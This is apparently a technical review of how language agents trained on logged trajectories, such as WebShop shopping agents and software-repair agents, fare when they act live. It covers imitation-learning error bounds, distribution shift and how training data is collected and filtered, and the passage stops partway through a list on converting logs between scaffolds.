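# Language agents trained on logged trajectories: moving from recorded data to live action in new environments

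## What changes when an agent leaves its training logs

A language agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a website, editing a file or calling a booking service, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Developers often train these agents on a log, a fixed set of recorded attempts at tasks by people, a stronger model or the agent itself. After training, the agent acts live in an environment that responds to its actions, often on websites, code repositories or tools that are not in the log. An agent that reproduces its recordings almost perfectly can still fail there, for two different reasons.

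Moving an agent from recorded data to live action is usually called "offline-to-online" transfer, where "offline" means learning without live interaction. The phrase has a fairly settled meaning in reinforcement learning, where an agent first trains on collected data and is then fine-tuned with a limited amount of live interaction, as in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (2026). Other usage is looser. *WebFactory* (2026) applies the phrase to web agents that practise in offline copies of websites and then run on the live ones. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026) treats the post-training of language models and "sim-to-real" transfer, from a simulator to the real world, as further names for much the same pattern. In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, the reversed phrase refers to a different problem, fitting a game-playing agent that learned live to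 a small amount of human preference data.

### The agent loop

In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. In one task, the agent is told to buy black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. It starts on a search page and types a query, and the shop returns a list of products. The agent opens one and picks a colour. It may also read the details page or go back and search again. Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt. Human experts took 11.3 steps on average, and an agent that Yao and colleagues trained to imitate people took 9.4.

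The shop then computes a reward between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the requirements that the purchase meets. The request for sneakers has four requirements (waterproof, soft sole, colour, price), so the right shoe in the wrong colour earns 0.75. A purchase of the wrong type of product scores lower still. A task succeeds only if the reward is exactly 1, and the task success rate is the share of tasks that succeed.

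With *u* for the instruction, *a* for an action and *o* for an observation (the environment's reply), the full record of one attempt is a trajectory:

$$\tau = (u, a_0, o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$$

An action usually has two parts. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*, write it as a stretch of reasoning followed by a tool call, and only the tool call reaches the environment. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, carries out the call and adds the reply to the next prompt. Before step *t* the agent therefore has the history

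$$h_t = (u, a_0, o_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

and its policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, gives a probability to each possible next action. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. One run of a policy from start to finish is a rollout.

In WebShop's formal description, the state is the web page. For most current language agents, the working state is the whole history, including the agent's own earlier words. Suppose two agents are on the same product page, but one of them wrote two steps ago that this was certainly the right shoe and only the colour remained to be chosen. The two models now have different inputs, so their next actions may differ too. Using the whole history is fairly recent. The 2022 imitation agent chose its clicks from the current page alone, and when Yao and colleagues added one past page and the last five actions, its average score fell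 from 59.9 to 57.3 out of 100.

### Learning from recordings and learning from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on examples of the desired output. A log supplies one example per step, with the history as input and the recorded action as the answer. For a log *D*, training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

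by raising the probability of each recorded action. The shop's pages appear in the input, but the sum leaves them out, since the agent never has to produce them. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. The policy that supplied the actions is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. Every history in the formula comes from the log, so the loss contains no term for what the student does after a mistake of its own.

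Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answer. The model acts, receives a reward, and the update makes actions with good results more likely and actions with bad results less likely, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. If the rewards already sit in a log and the learner adds nothing to it, this is offline reinforcement learning. Live reinforcement learning works on on-policy data, from situations that the model in training has reached itself. (Language-model researchers use "on-policy" more loosely as well, the RLHF Book's *Definitions* note, for data from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.)

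Many of the agent experiments of 2025 and 2026 use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores the attempts against each other. In the notation of Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, attempt *i* with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

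where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). Say that four attempts at the sneakers earn 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75, the standard deviation about 0.18, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update then favours the actions of the perfect purchase and discourages those of the worst one. GRPO normally gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a sensible search query in a failed attempt loses probability along with the bad click that followed it. And if all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group carries no signal about which actions to prefer. On WebShop, GRPO runs in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) averaged success rates of 56.8% and 66.1% in two set-ups, against 29% for the imitation agent of 2022.

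Both kinds of training raise the question of how far one policy lies from another, and the common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal, and otherwise its value can depend on the order in which they are compared. If a results page shows two plausible shoes, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.6, the divergence of the student from the teacher is 0.31, and that of the teacher from the student is 0.23. The original GRPO includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, though Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for training reasoning models turn the penalty off.

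### Why train on logs at all

Live reinforcement learning lets an agent practise exactly what it will later have to do, but it is impractical for many real services. Lyu and colleagues, who train agents for GitHub, Notion and the database system PostgreSQL, report that repeated live attempts cost money, run into rate limits and leave irreversible changes in production data. A shopping agent learning by trial and error on a real site, for example, would place many wrong orders. Such applications also lack ready-made tasks and automatic checks on success, and a simulator may not reproduce their behaviour faithfully. Li and colleagues add concerns about safety and privacy, and note that a trial can rarely be repeated under the same conditions in a live environment. For web agents, *DynaWeb* (2026) describes the cost and risk of real interaction as the fundamental constraint on live reinforcement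 learning. Live training can also be slow, since a single software-repair task can run to 80 turns.

Logs can also give reinforcement learning a better starting point, but this advantage has weakened. In 2022, Yao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to BERT, a small general-purpose text model, without training it by imitation first, and it did worse than a simple rule that buys the first search result. Language models are now much more capable before reinforcement learning begins. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its average result on WebShop rose from 28.6 to 86.5. An agent may not need logged demonstrations where practice is free and harmless, as in a simulated shop, so the case for logs is strongest where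 practice is expensive and can cause harm.

### The wrong item and the unfamiliar checkout

Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory as a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. With the history as the state, this becomes

$$P(\tau \mid u) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The first factor depends on the agent and the second on the environment. A log of demonstrations reflects the teacher's choices in the environment where they were recorded. Replacing the teacher with the student changes the first factor, and moving the student to another shop changes the second as well.

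The first change, covariate shift, is a difference between the situations in the log and those that the agent reaches by its own actions. It can occur even in the shop the agent trained on. For example, the agent might click a rain boot instead of the sneaker on the results page. The teacher seldom clicked the wrong product, so the log holds few histories that continue from such a page, and the student has had little training on how to leave it. It may pick the nearest colour and buy the boot. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, stress that in language agents covariate shift affects the agent's own text as well as the environment, because a mistaken sentence of reasoning stays in the history and shapes every later choice. They converted the trajectories of software agents into numerical vectors and found that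 student and teacher drifted further apart as the turns went on, which is why small errors can compound over a long task.

KL divergence can also measure the drift. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (*Revisiting DAgger* (2026)) trained a 4-billion-parameter student on teacher trajectories and measured its divergence from the teacher on 100 software tasks, in situations the student itself had reached. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126 as training on the teacher's recordings continued. The rise is modest and comes from one model size, but it fits the account of drift, because beyond some point more training on the teacher's situations did not bring the student closer to the teacher in the student's own situations.

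Real trajectories are messier than the rain boot example. One WebShop instruction asks for white blackout shades, 66 inches by 66. The human expert opened a wrong product, went back, shortened the query and bought the right shades in eight actions. An agent trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning searched for a width of 65 inches, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size, earning a reward of 0.2. This hasty purchase may owe more to reinforcement learning than to a lack of recoveries in the log. People do recover from mistakes in their recordings, as the expert did here, and reinforcement learning had cut the agent's average attempt from 9.4 steps to 4.8.

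Environment shift is a difference in the tasks, content, rules or interface of the environment itself. For example, clicking "Buy" on a WebShop product page completes the purchase, but another shop might have a basket, a delivery form and a confirmation page. A student that matches its teacher exactly on every WebShop page still has no recorded example of a basket. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful test for changes in the rules: two environments differ for the agent only if some way of acting in them would produce different observations or feedback. By this test, a shop that replaces its database but serves the same pages has not changed.

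Recovering from mistakes and handling a new site require different training data. A teacher who shows the student how to back out of wrong product pages on the old shop gives it no example of a delivery form. Flawless recordings from twenty other shops would include many checkouts but very few wrong turns. Old data may even do harm. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026), a theoretical paper, discusses an earlier algorithm that can do worse than purely live learning when the environment shift is large. *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews earlier offline-to-online methods, all of which assume that the live environment matches the log.

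In practice, the two shifts occur together. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one changed observation enters the history and affects all later decisions. If the shopping agent mistakes the basket page for a receipt and writes "order complete", an environment shift has led it to produce a history unlike anything in its log. The final record shows that no sneakers arrived but doesn't identify the cause.

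### Degrees of novelty

"Unfamiliar" covers anything from a new sentence to a new set of tools, and results mean little without knowing which.

| What is new | What may stay familiar | The shopping agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Site, pages and actions | A request for a lamp in the same shop |
| Site or repository | The kind of task | A second shoe shop with its own search engine and checkout |
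| Domain | General skills such as searching and filling in forms | Booking a doctor's appointment |
| Tools or interface | Sometimes the task itself | Buying through software commands instead of web pages |

The first three rows follow *Mind2Web* (2023), a collection of recorded web tasks. Its training set has 1,009 tasks from 73 websites. The tests comprise 252 tasks on familiar sites, 177 on new sites in familiar domains, and 912 from two domains excluded from training. Even the shift to new tasks on familiar sites can be smaller than it looks. *AdaptAgent* (2024) found that these tasks overlapped substantially with the training tasks, and rebuilt the split to keep the most similar ones out of the test.

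The last row does not clearly rank above the others, because a tool can change on a site that the agent has used for months. Lv and colleagues distinguish between renaming a tool that works as before, changing the documented behaviour of a tool that keeps its name, and merging, splitting or reordering a set of tools. An agent that learned names by rote may fail after the first kind of change, and the last kind requires a new plan.

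An early success shows how much the interface matters. Yao and colleagues ran their 2022 imitation agent on Amazon and eBay without further training, and it completed 27% and 21% of 100 tasks, respectively, compared with 29% in WebShop. The researchers converted each real page into the same simple text format that the agent had trained on, so the products and search engine were new but the interface was largely the same.

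Transfer is weaker when more changes at once. The 7-billion-parameter agent that Xi and colleagues trained on WebShop gained about 58 points on WebShop but an average of only 4.75 points across four other environments, including a household simulator and a crafting game. In the household simulator, it did slightly worse than before training. Domain, observations and actions all differ between these environments, so the average cannot show which difference weakened transfer. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Weasel* that recent web-agent studies mostly train on some tasks of a benchmark and test on others in the same environment, which is the smaller change in the first row of the table.

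## Why small errors grow once the agent acts for itself

Covariate shift starts with a single wrong action. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when an agent has learned purely by imitation, the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length. Later theorists found conditions under which this quadratic growth does not occur. A small language model imitating a large one meets some of those conditions but not others.

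### The quadratic bound

Suppose a task has a horizon of *T* steps, and each step receives a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). $J(\pi)$ is the average total penalty of a policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the teacher's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the student's. The teacher always takes the same action in the same situation. The error rate ε is the probability that the student would choose a different action from the teacher's, averaged over all the steps of the teacher's attempts. Developers can estimate ε from logged trajectories held out of training.

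Now let teacher and student start the same task side by side, with the same luck in how the environment responds.

1. Until the student first departs from the teacher, both are in identical situations. The chance that the first departure comes at step *t* is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the student's error rate at step *t* of the teacher's attempts.
2. Over the whole task, the chance of any departure is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \ldots + \varepsilon_T = T\varepsilon$.
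3. After a departure, the student may be in situations that the teacher never reached. The error rate puts no limit on its behaviour there, so every remaining step might cost 1, and at most *T* steps remain.

Multiplying the chance of a departure by its largest possible cost gives

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le T\varepsilon \cdot T = T^2\varepsilon$$

The extra cost also cannot exceed *T*, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of *T* and $T^2\varepsilon$. The paper attributes the $T^2$ factor to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

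With an error rate of 1% and a task of 50 steps, the bound is 25, half of the worst possible total. A student can reach this bound if it gets the first action wrong half the time and never recovers, but copies the teacher perfectly at the other 49 steps of the teacher's runs. It then averages half an error per 50 steps on those runs, which is an error rate of 1%, but its expected extra cost when it acts for itself is 25.

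Errors do less harm when they are spread evenly and independently across steps. With a 1% chance of error at each of 50 steps, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If the first error still ruins that step and every later one, a run loses about 10.9 steps on average. Independence is a strong assumption, however. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes a different pattern, in which runs either go fine or derail completely for reasons that researchers cannot yet predict.

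### Measuring errors where the student goes

The derivation shows that a student with a low error rate on the teacher's path may still do badly after a mistake, though it will not necessarily do so. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore measured the error rate in the situations the student itself reaches.

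Their proof hands the task over one step at a time. At first the teacher performs the whole task. Then the student takes the first step and the teacher finishes, then the student takes two steps, and so on until the student does everything. Each handover can add to the cost only if the student's action differs from the teacher's at that step. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now the average error rate in the student's own situations, the *T* handovers together give

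$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le uT\varepsilon$$

The example's extra cost falls from 25 to 0.5 with *u* = 1 and to 5 with *u* = 10, but stays at 25 with *u* = 50. The bound is roughly linear in the horizon only if the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, a condition called recoverability. DAgger, a training method in which the teacher labels situations the student has reached, has a guarantee of the same form plus a constant.

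Some actions are easier to recover from than others. An agent that opens the wrong product in WebShop can go back in a click or two, but "Buy" ends the attempt, so even a perfect teacher cannot undo a wrong purchase. Tool-using models often fail to recover from their errors. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, recovered from just over half of its errors in the multi-turn part of a function-calling benchmark, and that Qwen3-8B recovered from about 20%. These rates do not measure *u* directly, because each model was recovering from its own errors. They suggest that a developer should check how well the teacher recovers before relying on the linear bound.

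A language agent's history keeps every mistake, so recovery cannot mean returning to the state before the mistake. The bound still applies because *u* measures cost, and the teacher has recovered if it can finish the task at low cost with the mistakes still in the history.

Comparing 25 with 0.5 makes the second method look slightly better than it is, because it assumes a 1% error rate in both the teacher's situations and the student's own. The student's situations may be messier, and they may be harder for a small model to learn.

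### When the horizon drops out

Both bounds are stated in terms of a given error rate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how the student's performance depends on the number of recorded trajectories, and their results were much more favourable to cloning.

Summed over a trajectory, the ordinary cloning loss selects the policy under which the complete recordings are most probable, so training fits whole attempts as well as single steps. Statistical theory then limits the squared Hellinger distance between the student's distribution over trajectories and the teacher's:

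$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 2. Let *n* be the number of recorded trajectories, |Π| the number of policies that the student could possibly learn, and *R* the largest total reward for one attempt. If the teacher is deterministic and is itself one of those policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student's average reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

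$$\frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon does not appear. Take a task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, a million candidate policies and δ = 5%. The shortfall is then at most about 140/*n*, so 1,400 recordings guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the teacher's, whether the task takes 5 steps or 500. (A neural network has far more than a million settings, but similar results hold for infinite classes with a suitable measure of complexity.)

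The square disappears because Foster and colleagues count departures per attempt. Teacher and student see the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an attempt is the same whichever of them is acting. A low rate of departures on the teacher's recordings therefore means an equally low rate in live action. The classic bound is still correct, but it uses an error rate per step, which doesn't show how the errors cluster. A student that fails at every step of one task in a hundred and makes no errors on the rest also has an error rate of 1%, but its expected extra cost over 50 steps is at most 0.5.

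This result depends on several conditions. The student has to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, because with a separate policy for each step the number of candidate policies grows with the horizon. If rewards accumulate at every step, *R* grows too and the shortfall becomes linear in *T*. If the teacher randomises its actions, learning slows, and halving the shortfall can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, no interactive method beats cloning across all policy classes.

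Foster and colleagues ran experiments with students that had the same architecture as their teachers, so the central assumption held by design. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the student's shortfall stayed level or shrank slightly as the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps. A small transformer that had to close brackets in the right order did worse as the sequences grew longer. The researchers attribute this to the more complex policy that longer bracket sequences require, and the norms of the teacher's weights also grew with sequence length. Long agent tasks may well resemble the bracket task more than the walking task, because a longer software repair usually has more to keep track of.

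### A small student with a large teacher

A typical distillation project trains a model of a few billion parameters on the trajectories of a much larger one. It uses the right loss, shares parameters across steps and often has a success-or-failure reward. But the small model may be unable to reproduce the teacher under any setting of its parameters, which theorists call misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) describes the usual assumption that the student can reproduce the teacher as impractical.

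Without that assumption, cloning can produce a student that is worse than the best one in its class by a factor proportional to the horizon, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the best student is at a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 from the teacher, the cloned one can be at a distance on the order of 0.05 in a 50-step task, and more data does not help. The same barrier applies to any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step, including some interactive ones. A method that compares complete trajectories avoids it, but needs an impractical amount of computation. The proof of the barrier relies on a contrived case, in which the mismatch between the teacher and the best student shrinks exponentially with the horizon, so it does not establish that ordinary distillation loses this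 much.

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, trace the growing factor to the choice of distance. When they measured the gap between whole trajectories by KL divergence, the factor no longer depended on the horizon. But the KL divergence between two trajectory distributions is a sum over steps, so if even the best student differs from the teacher by a fixed amount at each step, the constant factor multiplies a gap that grows with the horizon.

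A teacher that makes occasional mistakes causes a different problem, even for a student of the same size. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered a good teacher whose actions are randomly corrupted with probability η, and a student that has to match the good teacher without copying the corruption. Only a fraction $(1-\eta)^T$ of recordings with *T* steps contain no corrupted action, which is about one in 200 at 10% noise and 50 steps. Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of recordings needed to learn can grow exponentially with *T* once η exceeds roughly 1/*T*. If the student can instead query the same noisy teacher in the situations it reaches itself, the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially. The student's own actions then determine what happens next, so a bad answer from the teacher makes one label wrong without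 affecting the rest of the attempt.

Experiments on modular addition and school mathematics supported the same conclusion. Training on the student's own attempts clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy and did about as well when the teacher was clean. Neither task has an environment that responds, but the finding may explain why developers see gains from this kind of training even when student and teacher share an architecture, which makes misspecification an unlikely cause.

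*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) complicates the case for interaction. It studies students that cannot represent the teacher and trains them to minimise the divergence of the student from the teacher, which lets a small model concentrate on the teacher behaviours it can manage. If the teacher gives enough probability to whatever the student might do, the best guarantees for training on recordings of the teacher have the same form as those for training on live attempts by the student. Training with common interactive objectives can even select the wrong student. For example, a poor candidate may keep landing on a confusing page that a good candidate seldom reaches but handles badly. The good candidate then looks worse on the poor one's attempts, so training keeps the poor one. Liu and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to situations that a candidate would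 rarely reach by itself.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the student. Their teachers were networks with 64 units per layer, trained on four simple control tasks, and their students had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger both did well at full width and got worse as the student shrank. A third method performed well even at the smallest width. Like DAgger, it queried the teacher in situations the student encountered, but it trained the student to learn how valuable each action was instead of copying the teacher's exact choices. If two shoes meet every requirement, for example, either is an equally good purchase, and a small model wastes capacity learning which one the teacher preferred. Viano and colleagues also proved that learning action values in this way does not work in general from recordings alone.

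These results are good reason to train a small student in the situations it reaches through its own actions, especially when the teacher is noisy. They do not support a general rule that training through interaction works better than training on recordings, and none of the experiments involved a language agent on a long task.

### Policies that fit the log for the wrong reasons

All of these bounds assume that the agent will act in the environment where the teacher made the recordings. The training loss depends only on the histories in the log, so two policies that agree on those histories have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. If the purchase button in the recorded shop is always the last link on the page, "click the purchase button" and "click the last link" have the same loss. In another shop, the last link might cancel the order. More recordings from the first shop would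 not help, because the purchase button would be the last link in those too.

A model can also learn the wrong rule when the environment stays the same. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that brakes when the light is on predicts the recorded driver's actions very well, since braking usually lasts for several moments. On the road it may never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. In control tasks and Atari games, policies given the previous action as an extra input fitted the recordings well but performed worse live than policies without it. Language agents have all their previous actions in their input. WebShop scores fell by 2.6 points when Yao and colleagues gave their agent its recent actions, which might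 be a case of this, though so small a drop could have many causes.

Ortega and colleagues, in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021), analyse a related failure, in which a model treats its own past actions as evidence. Suppose the person who recorded the log could see each customer's shoe size, and the student cannot. Half the customers take size 8 and half size 9. The recorded choice is always right, so a student that has learned the log perfectly picks size 9 half the time. In the log, however, a choice of 9 is also proof that the customer takes a 9, and the student's later actions follow that pattern. Having guessed, it skips the size guide and buys. The two relevant probabilities are

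$$P(\text{needs } 9 \mid \text{teacher chose } 9) = 1, \qquad P(\text{needs } 9 \mid do(\text{student chooses } 9)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where *do* marks an action that the agent chose without the hidden information. The student reproduces every probability in the log and still buys the wrong size half the time. Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions. Their remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which carry no evidence about what the agent could not see, while continuing to learn from the environment's replies. They show that a model can acquire this distinction if its training includes corrections to its own actions.

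### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that an agent can still learn from recordings how to find things out for itself. The researchers built simulated systems of a few variables that affected each other through hidden causal links. In each episode, an expert first experimented by setting variables and watching the others, then received a goal, such as making one particular variable as large as possible. The agent learned only by imitating records of these episodes. The researchers kept certain causal links out of the training data, then let the agent act live on systems that contained them.

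The agent discovered the new links by experiment and used them to reach its goals. It also applied the strategy to sets of variables it had never seen anyone experiment on. In a more complex visual environment, agents learned such strategies with the help of written explanations during training. A language model trained only to predict text could do something similar when its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning.

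These were small, simple environments in which experiments were safe and the agent had a set phase for them. An agent in a real shop has to decide for itself when to stop and check. The recordings also included the experiments, and not every log does. Foster and colleagues construct a case in which visiting one state would immediately reveal the right policy. The teacher has no need to go there, so neither cloning nor DAgger uses it. For the shopping agent, the useful recordings are those in which the teacher did not know the customer's size either and had to look it up.

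## Selecting logged trajectories and imitating them

Developers can rarely get exactly the recordings they want, so they collect what they can, then discard or rewrite much of it. In *Marathoner* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 computer tasks in each of three scaffolds. About a quarter of the runs in each scaffold passed every test and entered the training set, for a total of 40,820 trajectories.

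### Where the recordings come from

Human demonstrations can cover tasks that no available model can do, but they are expensive, so the collections are small. WebLINX, a set of human web sessions similar to Mind2Web, has 969 sessions for training. Such logs usually show what people did but not why. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 agent datasets and found written reasoning beside about 84% of tool calls overall, but beside none of those in Mind2Web. *CoT-Factory* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct missing reasoning from the recorded actions without rerunning the environment, though the result is a guess at what the person was thinking.

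Trajectories from a stronger model can include the reasoning it wrote as it worked. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro invent 3,000 tasks and carry them out on the six sites of WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. Training on the successful runs raised Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, from 31.0% to 41.5% on WebArena's own tasks, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2%. Training on the same runs with the reasoning removed raised Qwen3.5-9B to only 33.6%.

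Models can generate trajectories cheaply. *Explorer* (2025) produced 94,000 web trajectories at 28 cents per success. But this data is biased because it contains no successful runs on tasks the teacher model cannot do, and a weak teacher fails often. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 17% to 53% of Lù and Reddy's tasks, depending on the site, compared with 69% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash's data contained more steps, partly because failed attempts ran longer, but models trained on it did much worse on WebArena than those trained on Pro's data. A newer model is not always a better teacher. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower success rates than Gemini 3 Pro on four of the six sites.

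A model can record more successful trajectories when it follows tutorials written for people. *AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) filtered 20.8 billion web documents to find 23,430 usable tutorials. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, followed each tutorial on the live website, and GPT-4o with a separate prompt judged the result. This yielded 10,398 trajectories from 127 websites. On a sample of 400 tasks, the agent succeeded 52% of the time with a tutorial and 16% without one.

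The cost per usable trajectory depends heavily on the failures. Preparing 1,000 tutorials cost $0.89, but only 27.5% of them concerned the web. Replaying and judging 1,000 tasks cost $218.46, and 39.9% of replays succeeded. The price of 1,000 successful trajectories was therefore

$$\frac{0.89}{0.275} + \frac{218.46}{0.399} \approx 551 \text{ dollars}$$

or 55 cents each.

AgentTrek's instructions to its judge defined success generously. A run could count even if it did not save its changes or completed only one of two subtasks. A student trained on such runs may learn to stop early. Tutorials also go out of date. One was for booking a restaurant table on April 22, but the restaurant's calendar had already reached October. Adding AgentTrek data to human recordings still improved results. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, its step accuracy in new Mind2Web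 domains was 42.1% with AgentTrek data, 47.7% with Mind2Web's human data and 52.6% with both. The test favours the human data, which come from the same collection. *TongUI* later extended the idea to video, turning online videos and articles into a dataset called GUI-Net-1M.

A student can also learn from its own successful attempts, which need no teacher and already match its style. However, these attempts show only what the student can already do at least occasionally. *EvoCUA* (2026) therefore makes fewer attempts at tasks the student solves reliably and more at those where its results vary. A judge model then marks redundant steps so that training skips them. For impossible tasks, EvoCUA keeps only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure, which teaches the student to give up without copying the fruitless clicks.

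Any help given to the recording agent creates a further bias. In *Davinci-Tool* (2026), an agent first explores a set of tools, then uses notes from that exploration in a second run on a fixed request. The training examples omit the notes and replace the collection prompt with a new one. This is necessary because the student will not have the notes in live use, but the recorded actions still depend on them. If the agent opens the right submenu because a tutorial named it, the student is trained on what looks like a lucky guess. Lù and Reddy avoid the problem by giving hints about the expected outcome only to the judge.

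### Filtering the log

The usual first filter keeps only successful runs, a method called rejection sampling. When Lù and Reddy left it out, the student trained on 2,999 trajectories instead of 2,322, and its WebArena score fell from 41.5% to 37.0%. A student trained on only 715 successful trajectories also scored 37.0%, so training on the unfiltered log worked no better than training on about a quarter as many successful runs. The researchers have not measured how often their judge accepts a failed run as successful.

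Whether a run succeeds is a crude test of its individual steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates that about 61% of the software-repair runs collected for SWE-smith were discarded because they failed. In a manual check of 20 trajectories, however, at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Discarding failed runs also removes most attempts at hard tasks. Successful runs, meanwhile, may contain steps not worth copying. *WebShaper* (2025) recorded five attempts at each research question and removed the incorrect runs, along with correct ones that contained tool errors, severe repetition or reasoning that guessed a page's contents before reading it.

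Duplicates matter because the cloning loss sums over every recorded step, so a run that appears ten times counts ten times. Exact copies are easy to remove. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that prepare training data, also allows removing near-copies and structurally redundant examples. For the shopping agent, such examples might be fifty purchases that differ only in the name of the lamp.

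Limiting the number of trajectories per task reduces a related imbalance. Suppose the teacher tries two tasks ten times each, succeeding ten times on the easy one and once on the hard one. After the success filter, the easy task has ten times the weight in training. Capping each task at two trajectories reduces the ratio to two to one. There is little direct evidence on where to set such caps, but they can remove most of the data. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which collected runs for analysis rather than training, kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task and scaffold, and this removed 151,944 of about 180,000 runs. A single large dataset can also dominate. One collection supplies about 1.05 million of the 1.3 million trajectories that Song and colleagues gathered, so they sampled from the large datasets and used the small ones in full.

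The last check is for test tasks that have leaked into the log. Developers commonly test software agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, so Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, drew their training tasks from a collection that excludes those issues. The check has to match the kind of novelty the developer wants to measure. Lù and Reddy's WebArena score measures how well the student follows new instructions on familiar sites, because the training runs come from the same six sites as the test. Their better evidence on new sites comes from WorkArena, a benchmark on the business platform ServiceNow, which supplied none of the recordings. The student's score on the simpler tasks there rose from 33.3% to 51.5%.

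### Moving a run from one scaffold to another

A log follows the conventions of the scaffold that recorded it. One scaffold may identify a button by a number in the page's accessibility tree (a text outline of its elements), while another needs screen coordinates. Converting a log to another format can turn one action into several. When Xu and colleagues converted browser commands into mouse and keyboard actions, "clear this field" became a click, Ctrl+A and Delete. A developer who converts a run wrongly, or trains the student in one format and deploys it in another, creates an environment shift.

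The Agent Data Protocol reduces the work by giving all logs a common intermediate format. An action is a tool call, a piece of code or a message, each with room for an explanation, and an observation is text or a web page. Conversion takes three stages:

1. A script for each dataset translates its records into the common format.
2. A script for each scaffold turns the common format into that scaffold's prompts, actions and observations.
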